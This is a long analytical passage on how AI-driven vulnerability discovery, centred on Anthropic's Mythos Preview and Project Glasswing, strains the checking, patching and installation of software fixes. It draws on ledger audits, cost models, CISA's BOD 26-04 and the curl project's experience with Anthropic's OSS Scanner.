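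Testing a model only on flawed code doesn't reveal how many false alarms it raises, and each one takes time to check. In a hypothetical program with 10,000 functions (small units of code), one function has a serious flaw. Models A and B both always recognise a real flaw, but model A also flags about 5% of sound functions, while model B flags only about 0.1%. Both get full marks if a tester shows them just the flawed function. If they search the whole program, model A returns about 501 reports and model B about 11. At an hour per report, checking them all takes about 501 hours for model A and 11 for model B.

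Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Its skill with exploits helps, because a working exploit proves the flaw is real. A cheap model that recognises the same flaws could therefore still make the shortage of people to check reports much worse.

Another of Ottenheimer's arguments weakens this one. He pointed out that MIT patched the flawed code in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the unpatched version in 2008 and never applied the fix. Because the fix was in Mythos's training data, he concluded that the model had recalled the flaw instead of discovering it. This is possible, though he did not prove it, and FreeBSD's users were exposed either way. But the open-weight models could have learned about the same fix. If they only recalled the flaw, their success shows very little about whether they can find unknown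 ones.

Ottenheimer's better evidence came from Niels Provos, who had written the OpenBSD code containing the 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic showcased at launch. Using his own harness, Provos reproduced that discovery and then found new zero-days with Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. He concluded that organising the search well mattered more than having the strongest model. Cisco also ran six leading models over 1.8 billion lines of code, and Ottenheimer read its results as showing that success did not depend on Mythos. Finding new flaws is a much better test than finding published ones, but Ottenheimer's brief does not give how many flaws each model found or how many false alarms it raised, so it does not show how much better or worse Mythos was for the same money.

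If cheaper models are nearly as good at finding flaws, companies have less reason to pay Anthropic's prices, which was Ottenheimer's main concern. Withholding Mythos would also protect people less than Anthropic suggested. But the warning about patching would become more urgent, because more people, including the criminals Joyce described, could find flaws while the number of maintainers stayed the same.

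### The objection to "vulnpocalypse"

Other critics were more concerned with the language. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led vulnerability response at the US cyber agency CISA, recalled a speaker at an earlier meeting who wanted to "kill the word 'vulnpocalypse'" because it was inaccurate. She said she understood the objection, and argued that a serious threat is harder to act on when people give it a silly name and talk as if it were unsolvable (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

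The speaker may have been Jerry Gamblin of the firm Empirical Security. On 30 July, Gamblin gave a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled" at a forum held by the programme that issues CVE numbers. According to the CVE Program's meeting notes (2026), he argued that the catalogue was growing partly because more organisations were reporting flaws, and that only a small share of those flaws needed urgent action. He warned that panic could push managers into bad decisions. He wanted people to judge the danger by how many flaws were exploited and how many were fixed, rather than by the total number in the catalogue.

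Gamblin was right that a bigger catalogue does not by itself mean more danger, but most of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog were not in the catalogue yet. His colleague Ben Edwards explained at the same forum that people have to review and coordinate a finding before it becomes a published CVE. If those people are overloaded, unrepaired flaws can pile up much faster than the catalogue grows. Attackers used only a small share of flaws in the past, but that share may rise if AI makes exploits much easier to develop.

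Cerkovnik acknowledged the problem. Her team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, clearly more than a year earlier, and she said companies' product security teams felt "inundated". Her advice differed in emphasis from Anthropic's, which was mostly to patch faster. She told security leaders to work out how to convince their bosses that never patching some flaws "is an option". Leaving those flaws unpatched would shorten the queue without more maintainers, but defenders would have to predict which flaws attackers will ignore.

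The complaint about names was not really aimed at Anthropic's May report, which used the much milder "interim period". *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) says security specialists had been using "vulnpocalypse" for months before Mythos Preview appeared. It lists 25 such names, including Cable's "bugpocalypse" and Joyce's "deluge of vulnerabilities". By November, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, was reportedly warning of a "vulnerability tsunami".

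## Which step is short of capacity: checking, fixing or installing

In its May report, Anthropic treated checking, reporting and patching as one bottleneck. Readers who accepted the warning disagreed about where the shortage was, and some thought the worst delay came after the patch, when organisations have to install it. The answer affects where money should go, because paying volunteers to write patches achieves little if nobody has checked the reports, and a new patch does little for an organisation that is months behind on its updates.

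Unfinished work tends to pile up in front of the slowest step. Anthropic's figures for 22 May suggest that this step is checking, because about 4,450 findings rated high or critical were still unchecked, while 1,282 known flaws were waiting for a report or a patch. The figures don't show whether anyone installed the patches.

### Checking

The most careful case for checking comes from Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a paper from May. "Bugonomics" is their name for the economics of producing, proving, ranking and fixing flaws. They divide the cost of a search into five parts:

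1. generating candidate reports;
2. validating them, which includes reproducing each problem and removing duplicates;
3. proving impact, meaning that an attacker could do real harm;
4. preparing a repair package, with a patch and tests;
5. the recipient's work of ranking, reviewing and releasing the fix.

People often quote the first cost as if it were the price of a finding. Pesoli and colleagues object that a defender can't use a candidate until somebody has validated it, so they add the first two costs and divide by the number of real vulnerabilities:

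cost per validated finding = (G + V) ÷ (N × s)

G is the cost of generating the candidates, V is the cost of validating them, N is the number of candidates, and s is the share that are real. V includes the cost of checking the wrong candidates, because a checker cannot know in advance which ones to skip.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws for $10,000, each takes an hour to check at $150 an hour, and 20% are real. The table shows what happens when one or two of these invented numbers change.

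| Invented case | Generation | Validation | Real findings | Cost per validated finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10,000 | $150,000 | 200 | $800 |
| Generation costs a tenth as much | $1,000 | $150,000 | 200 | $755 |
| The same, but only 10% are real | $1,000 | $150,000 | 100 | $1,510 |
| Checking takes half as long | $10,000 | $75,000 | 200 | $425 |

Cutting the cost of generating candidates by 90% lowers the cost of a finding by less than 6%. If the cheaper model is also wrong more often, the cost of a finding nearly doubles. A better model therefore helps mainly by being right more often. If 90% of the candidates were real, close to the rate that checkers found for Mythos Preview, the cost of a finding would fall from $800 to about $178.

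The example assumes that checking costs 15 times as much as generation, but real searches may be quite different. Pesoli and colleagues tried to estimate how the cost was split in an earlier search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Nobody published the costs, so the researchers assumed $5,000 to $20,000 for generation. For checking, they assumed half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour, or $5,600 to $56,000 in total. Generation could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 78% of the combined cost. This supports their claim that checking can cost about as much as running the model, but it does not show that checking is the larger cost. They ask companies to publish the hours that checkers and maintainers spend, which would settle the question for any given search.

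Their model also covers the later steps. In the invented example, suppose preparing a repair package takes four hours for each real flaw and the maintainer needs six more to review and release it, all at $150 an hour. Each real flaw then costs $2,300: $50 for generation, $750 for checking and $1,500 for the repair. Fixing is the most expensive part, and generation is about 2% of the total.

Volunteers often do their share of this work unpaid. Pesoli and colleagues want whoever finds a flaw to pay for validation and the repair package before reporting it, and they would judge a search by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. The unvetted reports that some maintainers accepted from Anthropic would not meet the validation requirement.

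Seemant Sehgal, chief executive of the security-testing firm BreachLock, goes further in a commentary for SC Media, arguing that repair "was never a patching capacity problem" and that validation was always the weak point. Sehgal means a different kind of checking from confirming that a flaw is real, which a finder or maintainer has to do only once. Every organisation that runs the software has to work out for itself whether it uses the affected version, whether an attacker could reach it, and who is responsible for the machine.

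Sehgal points out that more than 40,000 CVEs came out last year, while CISA's KEV catalogue has collected only about 1,300 since 2021. This is a good reason to sort flaws before patching them, but it does not show that sorting is slower than patching. Sehgal, whose company sells tests that help with the sorting, gives no measurements of either. The commentary also suggests counting how many findings a team can investigate and assign each week, which is easy to try. Most security leaders Sehgal asks have no way to measure this.

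Changes at two bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, suggest that the step short of capacity varies from project to project. The curl project ended its paid bounty because of the work of checking poor reports. But according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty because maintainers were falling further behind in fixing the flaws that were found.

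### Deciding what to fix

Sistany, writing in September, thinks the shortage lies in what a vendor does with a flaw after confirming it. Finding flaws and writing patches are both becoming cheaper, but users remain exposed if the vendor releases the product without the repair. Sistany's measure is remediation coverage:

remediation coverage = vulnerabilities remediated ÷ vulnerabilities identified

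The "residue" is the flaws left over, which the vendor knows about and ships anyway. A flaw counts as identified only after somebody has confirmed it and removed duplicates. It counts as remediated only if it is gone from the product, so a workaround does not count. By these rules, neither The Decoder's comparison in May nor Anthropic's count of flaws patched with Claude Security measures coverage.

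A vendor can raise its coverage by searching its code less thoroughly. Suppose a vendor finds 200 flaws and fixes 120, so its coverage is 60%. If it had scanned only half its code, found 100 flaws and fixed 80, its coverage would be 80% despite fixing 40 fewer flaws. Sistany therefore wants companies to publish the scope and settings of their scans alongside the ratio. No vendor publishes the ratio yet, so the claim that coverage is the real constraint remains untested.

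Coverage can also make the remaining danger look smaller than it is. Companies tend to fix the easiest flaws first. The harder ones are often architectural, arising from how a program's parts fit together, and Sistany argues that attackers value these most because so much else depends on the faulty part. Suppose that 10 of 100 flaws are architectural and each is worth five times as much to an attacker as an ordinary one. If the company fixes 60 ordinary flaws, it has removed 60% of the flaws but only 43% of their value to attackers (60 ÷ 140). A quarter of the remaining flaws are architectural, up from a tenth.

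Sistany concedes that the pattern has exceptions. A memory bug in code that reads files from strangers can be easy to fix and very valuable to an attacker. The wolfSSL certificate flaw was also critical and quick to fix. The argument is plausible for a company that orders its queue by the effort each fix takes, but the strength of the bias in practice is unknown.

The list of unfixed flaws is itself a target, and Sistany thinks it is worth more to an attacker than the source code. Every company that scans its own code now builds up such a list, so the danger of a leak extends beyond Anthropic and its partners. Many companies keep the list in the same system as their ordinary bug reports, where the same people can read it. Delay also adds work to the repair, because a company that fixes a flaw after release has to correct older versions as well and persuade customers to upgrade.

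Some vendors have obtained certificates for products with known flaws. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, an evaluator may accept a flaw if exploiting it would take a more capable attacker than the certificate covers. The evaluator bases that judgement partly on the time and expertise an attack would need, and AI reduces both. But the scheme reviews a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks become easier.

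### Whether automated repair would help

AI can also write patches, but its benchmark results don't show that it could clear the backlog. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in benchmarks of C and C++ code, and commercial tools whose patches developers accept 60% to 70% of the time. A plausible patch stops the known attack and passes the program's existing tests. The benchmarks consist of flaws that somebody has already located and can reproduce, which are the easiest kind to repair.

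Sistany mainly objects that writing the patch is only a small part of the work. Engineers also have to find out what else the change might break, carry it over to older versions that customers still use, and fit it into a release. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a maintainer can review one security fix by hand, but nobody can properly understand a hundred fixes that each change how the program behaves. If automated tools clear the easy flaws first, a higher share of the remaining flaws will be architectural.

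How much this matters depends on how long each part takes. Suppose a complete repair takes 20 hours. If writing the patch takes five of them, a tool that writes it instantly lets the same team complete a third more repairs. If writing takes 15, the team can complete four times as many.

Sistany accepts that the argument fails if writing patches takes most of the effort, and knows of no published breakdown that would settle the question. The anecdotes conflict. Some Claude Security customers went from scan to patch in a single sitting, while many of Anthropic's partners still found triage and patching slow. Carrying a patch over to an older version is largely a coding task, and Sistany describes automated tools for this and for predicting side effects as achievable. Making patches easier to write is unlikely to remove the constraint by itself, but AI that also did the surrounding work might.

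Sistany cites figures from Verizon as evidence that cheaper repair has not yet kept up with discovery. The figures cover how organisations install existing patches, so they are weak evidence of how quickly vendors write patches. Sistany acknowledges the difference and uses the figures because they are the closest public data.

### Installing

Verizon's annual study of data breaches, published three days before Anthropic's report, has the best numbers on installation. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that more than 13,000 organisations had fully remediated only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43. The share left untouched rose from 12% to 16%, according to Sistany.

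The study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the model did not cause these results. Verizon attributed the decline to a sharp rise in the number of vulnerabilities organisations had to deal with. Organisations were therefore already falling behind on installing patches before the surge Anthropic described, and any patches from that surge will add to the same backlog.

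The figures also count against Sehgal's claim that patching capacity was never the problem. Attackers are known to have used every flaw in the KEV catalogue, so organisations don't have to work out whether these flaws are dangerous. They still have to find their affected machines and decide whether an attacker could reach them, which may explain some of the delay. But if validation were the only constraint, these flaws should be among the easiest to deal with, and organisations left nearly three-quarters of them partly or wholly unrepaired.

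*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from the security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with over a billion anonymised records. Qualys counts instances, so one flaw on a hundred machines counts a hundred times. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open four weeks after CISA added the flaw to the catalogue, up from 27% in 2024. Over the same year, the total number of instances rose 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million.

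By these figures, organisations closed about 216 million instances within four weeks in 2024 (73% of 295.8 million) and about 343 million in 2025 (65% of 527.3 million), an increase of 59%. The backlog still grew because the number of instances grew faster. Scanning more machines would also raise Qualys's total, but would not by itself explain why a larger share stayed open.

The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. Like Anthropic's two-week average, this figure covers only completed repairs. Organisations closed the instances they reached about as quickly as before, but left a larger share open.

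Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on any process that depends on human approval. Alex Pinto, the study's lead author, said in a presentation reported in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible." If Pinto is right, much of the advice from Anthropic and the NCSC is unrealistic. But a 59% increase in a single year does not look like a fixed limit. The data better support the weaker conclusion that the present way of working cannot keep up with the present growth. Abbasi recommends replacing manual approval with automated repair, which Qualys sells.

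Some organisations start patching a flaw before it reaches the KEV catalogue. In 2025 they patched 63.7 million instances before listing, 30% more than the year before, but the share of all instances patched this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Better prioritisation evidently helps, but it did not keep pace with the growing number of instances either.

Installing patches faster also cannot stop attacks that begin before a patch exists. Pesoli and colleagues cite a VulnCheck count of 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025. Attackers had used about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE was published. The first known attacks on the other 71% came later, so quick installation could have protected people if a patch was available by then.

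### What the law requires

European law gives vendors a good deal of freedom in deciding whether to act on a flaw they know about. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The duty also covers products already on the market, but it begins only when somebody is actively exploiting the flaw, as Sistany explains. A manufacturer that finds a critical flaw, records it and decides not to fix it does not have to report it under the Act until an attacker uses it. The Act's requirements on patching do not apply until 11 December 2027.

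A compliance specialist suggested to Sistany that the rule might still speed up repairs, because a manufacturer can avoid the 24-hour reporting duty by fixing a flaw before anyone exploits it. Sistany accepts that this gives the manufacturer a reason to fix the flaws outsiders are most likely to find. It does not give the manufacturer more engineers, so other flaws, which may include the architectural ones, wait longer. If AI makes outsiders likely to find every kind of flaw, the manufacturer will have a reason to fix them all, but only the same engineers to do it.

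Other European laws leave a similar gap. Data protection rules apply after a breach, and liability for defective products arises after harm, although a written decision to postpone a repair would then be useful evidence in court. According to Sistany, the gap exists because regulators can observe an attack but cannot easily find out what a company's engineers knew.

The exception, in Sistany's view, is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued to US federal civilian agencies on 10 June 2026. It covers organisations that run software, so it concerns installing patches. An earlier directive had told agencies to fix flaws in the KEV catalogue aggressively. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) tells them to act quickly on high-risk flaws while "deferring action against low-risk vulnerabilities". According to CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, an agency's deadline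 depends on four things: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control.

| System and attack | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
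| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Exposed and automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days* |

*The agency must also check whether an attacker has already broken in.

An agency has three days to fix a flaw on a public server if an attack would be easy to automate and would give the attacker total control, even when the flaw is not in the KEV catalogue. Taking the server off the public internet extends the deadline to 60 days. If CISA later adds the flaw to the catalogue, the deadline returns to three days and the agency must look for signs of a break-in. A flaw that waits for the "next upgrade" has no fixed deadline. Sistany thinks CISA was right to allow this, since agencies would ignore an order to patch everything promptly, but observes that leaving known flaws unfixed is now official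 policy.

Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. Lawyers at Wiley Rein called them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and noted that CISA's guidance does not deal with flaws that have no patch. Missing ratings may also be a difficulty. CISA says it publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every CVE, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs. Agencies would have to assess the rest themselves or buy the ratings from a company such as VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, so a directive meant to save effort on patching may add to the work of checking.

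Sistany treats the directive as an exception because of when its clock starts. The time runs from the day CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue or the day the agency records it on one of its own systems, whichever comes first. An agency can therefore have a duty to repair a flaw that nobody has exploited, simply because it knows the flaw is there. CISA can enforce this because it had already required agencies to report their vulnerabilities, mostly through automated systems, so it would easily notice if an agency stopped looking.

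Without an independent record of what vendors have found, a duty to fix every known flaw could discourage people from searching. Sistany calls this a "tax on looking" and traces the worry to Rescorla. If Sistany is right, vendors should report finding fewer flaws after a government imposes such a duty without that record. If the number held steady, Sistany would be wrong.

The exception is narrower than it appears because the directive identifies flaws by their CVE numbers. An agency's "internal knowledge" is that a flaw with a public identifier affects one of its machines, whereas a vendor may know of a flaw that nobody else has heard of, as was the case for most of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog. The directive could still affect vendors indirectly, because it tells agencies to review their contracts for changes needed to comply, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive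 on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes. Sistany considers purchasing the quickest way to get better information, since a buyer can ask a vendor for its remediation coverage without waiting for a new law.

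## What became of the flaws Anthropic reported, June to November 2026

In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers had used little of the 90 days that its disclosure policy gave them. By then, it had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The number of known patches did grow more than sixfold, but Anthropic reported new flaws much faster than maintainers fixed the old ones. As a result, the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

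### The June expansion

On 2 June, eleven days after its warning, Anthropic announced it would extend Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many worked in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people, and it wanted them to adapt before other companies released similar models. Many existing partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Anthropic was also talking to third parties about reviewing and patching open-source flaws on a much larger scale.

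Outsiders can see very little of what the partners found, because the ledger covers only Anthropic's own search of open-source software. According to CNA, some partners reported in a survey that they had found a total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's open-source search found another 5,500 between April and October, about 4% of the combined total. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, which would make the visible share even smaller. These figures count only discoveries, so they do not show whether the partners kept up with repairs.

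### Whether the patches came once the deadlines had passed

Comparing patches with all reports is a little unfair to maintainers, because some reports are always new. A fairer comparison uses only the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, whose 90 days had all run out by 20 August. On 8 September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all 421 fixed flaws from that group, maintainers had patched only 26% of it.

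So the early date of the May count does not explain most of the missing patches. Some of the 1,596 reports did not need a patch, though, since Anthropic had sent about 70% of them without an independent check. If a third of the reports were wrong or duplicates, the 421 patches would cover at most 40% of the rest. Anthropic may also have missed some patches in its count.

The backlog equation shows what happened between 22 May and 2 November:

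1,499 unpatched + 3,491 newly reported − 532 patched = 4,458 unpatched

New reports averaged about 149 a week and patches about 23, so maintainers would have needed to work more than six times as fast to keep the backlog steady. Their pace rose from roughly 21 patches a week up to early September to 26 a week after that.

Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%, but at least 3,000 of the reports they answered had no patch that Anthropic knew of. This suggests a shortage of time more than a failure to notice the reports, although maintainers may also have replied that some findings were not worth fixing.

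A backlog of confirmed flaws had also built up before they were reported to maintainers. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this review. The difference is about 4,100, up from about 1,260 in May. Some of these may have already been reported by someone else, or sent out by Anthropic before the firms checked them. Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step", but the firms were confirming flaws faster than Anthropic passed them on.

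In June Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its 23,019 candidate flaws at its pace so far. By November Anthropic had 32,879 unreported candidates, which would take more than four years at its average pace since May. Neither number is a forecast, because many candidates will turn out to be wrong or not worth reporting.

### Reading the ledger

Garrity, who audits the ledger for VulnCheck, gave a much bleaker account of the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026) reports that total findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while fixed flaws rose only from 202 to 217. Garrity called this "a staggering failure".

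The table gives the status of every ledger entry at both audits. The last column leaves out duplicates and withdrawn entries.

| Status in the ledger | Early September | 2 November | Share of all entries, November | Share of active entries, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 | 66.2% | 92.2% |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
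| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 | 22.5% | – |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | 5.7% | – |
| Total | 2,736 | 7,349 | 100% | 100% (5,276) |

Press accounts mixed up these totals. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) described the 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13% of the 5,276 active entries, but they are 92% of the active entries and 13% of all 37,966 findings. Garrity's statement that 4.4% of findings were duplicates makes duplication look rare. Anthropic had identified duplicates only among the 7,349 findings in the ledger, where they made up more than a fifth.

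The increase of only 15 fixes is misleading too. Over the same two months, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of Garrity's figures, explains that the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, while the ledger's 217 includes only those marked "fixed".

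Anthropic's glossary does not define "fixed", so the reason for the gap is unclear. Anthropic usually waits 45 days after a patch before publishing details, and may not mark the flaw as fixed until it publishes. If so, at 26 patches a week, the delay would account for about 170 of the roughly 410 missing flaws. Slow record-keeping may explain others. In September Garrity found 70 entries in Anthropic's separate list of CVEs but 82 in the main ledger, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the records properly.

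Anthropic also updates the ledger in batches. In June, Garrity called the next 30 days "the real test" of whether Anthropic would publish findings on time, but the company did not update the ledger until late summer. The reveal dates it added then did not match the days the entries had appeared. An outsider therefore cannot reliably calculate the rate of repair by comparing two versions of the ledger.

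Garrity's own list, compiled from CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger, gives some idea of what is missing. By November he had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of flaws marked as fixed in the ledger but only 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to then. Some of the 442 may still be unfixed, since a flaw can have a CVE number without a patch.

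VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws. This is mildly reassuring about the flaws Anthropic has disclosed, but it is little help in judging the danger of the backlog, because most of the 37,966 findings have no public record that anyone could match an attack to.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick points out, and ended its November post with an advertisement. It benefits if readers distrust the free alternative. Its individual counts are largely consistent with Anthropic's published figures, but the conclusions Garrity drew from them are weaker.

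Anthropic's true-positive rate rose from 91.4% in September to 94.2% in November. Garrity doubted that it could rise while so many findings were being withdrawn or marked as duplicates. But the rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and a repeated report of a real flaw still counts as a true positive, so the rate can rise even when there are many duplicates. Neither the rate nor the number of duplicates measures how useful the reports are to maintainers.

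Garrity's comparison of severity grades is better evidence on that point. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Inflated grades are a problem for maintainers who use them to decide what to read first.

### What the duplicates say about rediscovery

Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it proves to be the same bug as another of its own findings. The 1,654 duplicates therefore do not confirm Garrity's September warning that other people would find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, although he treated them as confirmation.

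Flaws that outsiders already knew about are more likely to be among the 419 withdrawals, which also include findings Anthropic retracted and entries it replaced after editing the details. Anthropic gives a reason for a withdrawal only if it had already revealed the flaw, so outsiders cannot work out how many withdrawals there were of each kind.

According to the September audit, maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 are among the 202 then marked as fixed, they make up 9% of the fixes, close to the 7.7% that Ozment found in Microsoft's bulletins two decades earlier. Maintainers may have removed some of the 18 by accident while rewriting code, but the ledger's late patch dates may hide other cases.

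The internal duplicates are still relevant to rediscovery because Anthropic's models kept finding the same bugs. An attacker with a comparable model would probably find many of them too, though fewer than Anthropic found again by rerunning its own models with its own methods.

Maintainers had noticed in the spring that different people could send in the same flaw several days running, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Willy Tarreau maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads traffic across servers. He said that he and others were giving up embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy. He thought them "pointless" for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else could publish the same flaw the next day.

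### The OSS Scanner

On 8 October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects for free on request and sends them the model's reports without human review. Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", Infosecurity Magazine reported. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

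Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) describes how software projects apply for Anthropic's free AI security scans. A maintainer submits a description of the project and a test environment without internet access to a public repository. Anthropic decides case by case, favouring projects that matter to infrastructure and to users' security. By the day of the announcement, 116 projects had applied. Anthropic based the programme on OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service that Google has run since 2016.

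An enrolled project gets an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email, then further scans for new flaws and any that earlier scans missed. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and sometimes proposes a patch. Maintainers can tell the scanner how they rate severity and which inputs an attacker could control. That could prevent some of the false alarms that arise when a model scans without a project's threat model.

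Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test of an early version of the scanner, which forms part of Anthropic's case for the tool. Professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A working exploit helps most because it lets an engineer confirm the flaw at once.

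Anthropic also argues, reasonably, that a finding protects nobody while it waits months for a reviewer, and that somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. The company acknowledged that the scanner can exaggerate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. Projects can pause the reports or leave the service. Unchecked findings have no 90-day deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later validates the flaw. This spares maintainers from deadlines on mistaken reports, but it also removes the pressure to fix the flaws that are real.

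Garrity objected, correctly, that the scanner moves the work of validation to the maintainers whom Glasswing was supposed to help. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on how much of their time the reports take and how many serious flaws the reports describe.

### What happened at curl

curl provides the most detailed public test. The project enrolled at the end of October, and on 5 November it received a single email with 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. When Garrity published his audit four days later, the maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity, and had nine left to assess.

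Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, published the final verdicts on daniel.haxx.se on 18 November. He listed five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and four reports that described no real problem. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities had dropped from six to five, so the maintainers had apparently changed their minds about at least one.

The five out of 45 at curl amount to 11%, compared with the 88% of findings that met the criteria in Anthropic's test. But Anthropic had tested only findings rated high or critical, while the scanner had rated almost all of the curl reports as low, and curl had raised its bar for that grade. The shares of reports that described a real problem of some kind are much closer, at 41 of 45 for curl (91%) and 96 of 97 in the test (99%). Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

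Stenberg did not say how many hours the work took. If each report took between half an hour and two hours to check, the range Pesoli and colleagues assumed for Firefox, all 45 would have taken about 23 to 90 hours. That is 4.5 to 18 hours for each confirmed vulnerability, not including time to write patches. The project also got 36 other bugs to fix, but Stenberg described many of the problems as theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into them.

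By 18 November, less than two weeks after the email arrived, the curl team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, a far higher share than the 12% of reports patched across all projects. But curl is a poor guide to the others, because Stenberg works on it full time and the team merges about 11 changes a day. The team also handled these reports in public, under a new policy for minor flaws, so anyone could propose a fix.

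Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial. He also thought someone else would probably have found and reported the same problems if curl had not asked for the scan. If so, leaving the scanner would save the maintainers little work.

Not all of Anthropic's findings in curl were trivial. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project had brought its October release forward by a few weeks because of one "rather significant flaw". DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) reports that Stenberg credited Anthropic with finding a curl flaw, which is probably this one. Finding one such flaw may be worth more to users than the whole batch of 45.

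### How much work the scanner moves to volunteers

The ledger supports Garrity's objection more strongly than the curl results do. By early October Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but on 2 November it counted only 3,225. It explained that it had stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn. So roughly a third of the unchecked reports seem to have been repeats or mistakes. Maintainers had agreed to check whether findings were real, but they also had to sort out Anthropic's duplicates, which Anthropic could have done before sending the reports.

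KIberblick also uses AI to search for flaws in open-source software, and it verifies each finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. Its average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports alone does not explain why Anthropic's patch rate is so much lower. Verifying findings first may explain the difference, but KIberblick's figures are self-reported, and it may have picked more responsive projects or flaws that were easier to fix.

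The scans are free to projects, funded by what Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes as $35 million in Claude credits. Like the credits Anthropic offered in April, these do not pay for volunteers' time, so the extra work remains. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic intends the scanner for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to investigate more. More unchecked reports would add to the backlog of a project that is already behind.

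## Whether vendors with access to Mythos became slower at fixing

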